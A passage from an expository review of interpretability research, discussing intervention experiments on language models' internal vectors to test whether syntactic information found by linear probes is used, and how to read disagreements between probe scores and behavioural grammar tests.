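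Lu and colleagues used two interventions on the vectors to test whether a model uses the information that their probe detects. In the first, they shifted the small Qwen model's vectors along the direction that the probe had identified. This corrected none of the model's 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions, at any strength they tried. The result suggests that the output does not depend on that direction, which is unsurprising if the probe had mainly learnt to recognise verbs.

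In the second, they replaced a sentence's vectors at one layer with those from another sentence of the same language and pattern. They compared vectors from sentences the model had answered correctly with vectors from sentences it had got wrong. In the small model, vectors from correctly answered sentences fixed up to 37 percentage points more of the wrong subject-control answers. The effect peaked ten layers after the probe's best layer, and the 14-billion-parameter model showed the same delay. In two models without instruction training, the peak was at or near the probe's best layer.

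Lu and colleagues infer that instruction training moves the usable form of the information to later layers. The experiment shows that some later vectors affect the answer, but the exact layers are uncertain. On object control in the small model, the same measure was −35 points at layers 22 to 24 and +35 points at layer 26, a large change for so few sentences.

Other interventions have linked probes to behaviour. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker and colleagues (2021) altered the information that a probe had identified, and this changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. The effects varied across models and probes, so each combination of model and probe needs its own test.

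### What a disagreement counts against

Probes and behavioural tests measure different things, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show that either is wrong. A model may choose *aggravate* over *aggravates* by tracking whether the subject is plural, without representing the rest of the syntax tree. A probe may also extract a tree easily from the model's vectors even if the model does not use that tree to produce its output.

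The results from the 32 models are a reason not to use UUAS to rank models by grammatical ability. A researcher who wants to know which of two models handles agreement better should test agreement directly. The results don't count against the narrower claim that a linear map can extract much of a sentence's tree from a model's vectors, because that claim implies nothing about BLiMP scores.

A gap between probe scores and behaviour can come from a faulty measurement. The small Qwen model's probe failed on new verbs, so its gap is evidence against the probe. For the larger model, the behavioural test is in doubt because the answers changed with the format of the question. A gap suggests that a model holds information it does not use only if it remains when the probe is tested on new verbs and the question format is varied. An intervention can then test whether changing that information alters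 the answer.
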